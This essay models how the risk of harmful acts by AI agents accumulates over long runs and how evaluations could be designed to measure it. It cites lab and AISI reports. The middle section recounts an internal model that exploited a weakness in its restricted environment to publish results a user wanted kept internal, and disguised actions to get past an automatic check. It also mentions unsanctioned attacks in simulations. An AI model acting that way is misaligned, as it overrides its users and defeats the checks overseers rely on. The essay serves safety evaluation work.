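If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a harmful act at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one harmful act is about 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000. To keep the risk at 1% over 10,000 steps, a developer would have to make harmful acts a hundred times rarer per step.

A decline in ability reduces this risk somewhat, because an agent that breaks down early has less time to do harm. The next table shows results for a 10,000-step job in which a breakdown or a harmful act ends the run. The chance of a harmful act is 1 in 10,000 at every step.

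| Chance of breaking down at each step | Run gets through all 10,000 steps without a breakdown, harmful acts aside | Harmful act before the run ends |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | practically 0 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 37% | 43% |
| 0 | 100% | 63% |

The agent behaves the same way in every row and does more harm only because it works for longer. An improvement that lets agents finish longer jobs can therefore increase the number of accidents per run, even if the rate per step stays the same. But a better agent may instead do the same job in a tenth of the steps, which would reduce its exposure to a tenth.

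OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems of this kind in an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, a user told it to share its results only inside the company, but the task's instructions were to publish them. After about an hour, it found a weakness in its restricted environment and published the results. In another case, it disguised what it was doing to get past an automatic check. Each action could look acceptable by itself, although the sequence served a purpose nobody would have approved.

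OpenAI suspended access to the model, then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The size of the improvement is unknown because OpenAI tested only a small set and gives no rates. In the numerical example, a monitor that stopped nine out of ten harmful acts would lower the chance of at least one getting through over 10,000 steps from 63% to 10%.

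The account also shows that assuming a constant chance of a harmful act per step is too simple. These actions followed an obstacle, so the risk was probably concentrated at moments when the agent was stuck. A test that never blocks the agent would underestimate this risk, however many steps it included. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember helped them follow the rules for longer. If an agent stays capable but forgets its instructions, the chance of a harmful act rises during the run, so the risk is higher than the table assumes. Losing rules in a summary, or refusing less often in a long context, would have the same effect.

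OpenAI concludes that evaluation runs should be as long as the runs in actual use. A thousand clean runs of 30 steps contain as many steps as three runs of 10,000, but they provide no evidence about what happens after step 30.

### What a forecast needs

To predict whether a better base model will produce a more capable or more dangerous agent, researchers need to measure at least two generations of models in the same harness. Otherwise, they can't tell an improvement in the model from one in the software around it. They also need to test several task lengths to see the shape of the decline, and several levels of context fill to separate the effect of more text from the effect of more steps. Running each combination with and without compaction shows whether the agent depends on its full history. Researchers need repeated runs to estimate both pass@k and pass^k, and they have to score each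 run both for success and for whether the agent kept to its rules.

Such an experiment is large but feasible. Two generations, four lengths, three levels of fill and compaction on or off make 48 combinations, or 960 runs at 20 runs each. If every run cost $85, the price of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6, the total would be about $82,000, but short runs would cost much less. With 20 runs per combination, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, so the experiment would detect a collapse but not a gradual decline between two neighbouring lengths.

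Estimating the risk of rare accidents requires more data. If the 960 runs averaged 32 steps, they would contain about 31,000 steps. If none of those steps included a harmful act, researchers could say with 95% confidence that the rate for both generations combined is below 1 in 10,000 per step. Even then, the risk of at least one harmful act over 10,000 steps could be almost 63%.

AISI's published work comes closest to this design. It has tested many models on the same network with the same token budget, usually ten times each, and reports average steps, completions and the effect of the token budget. But its reports on The Last Ones don't compare results at different levels of context fill or with and without compaction, and they don't score whether models follow rules. AISI has studied rule-following in other simulations, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned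 attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding, but the two tests gave the agents very different work. A rate per task also depends on how long the tasks are. If a new model produces half as many warnings per step but people give it jobs four times as long, the number per job doubles. Comparisons between generations are therefore most useful for forecasting when they include the number of steps.

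Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
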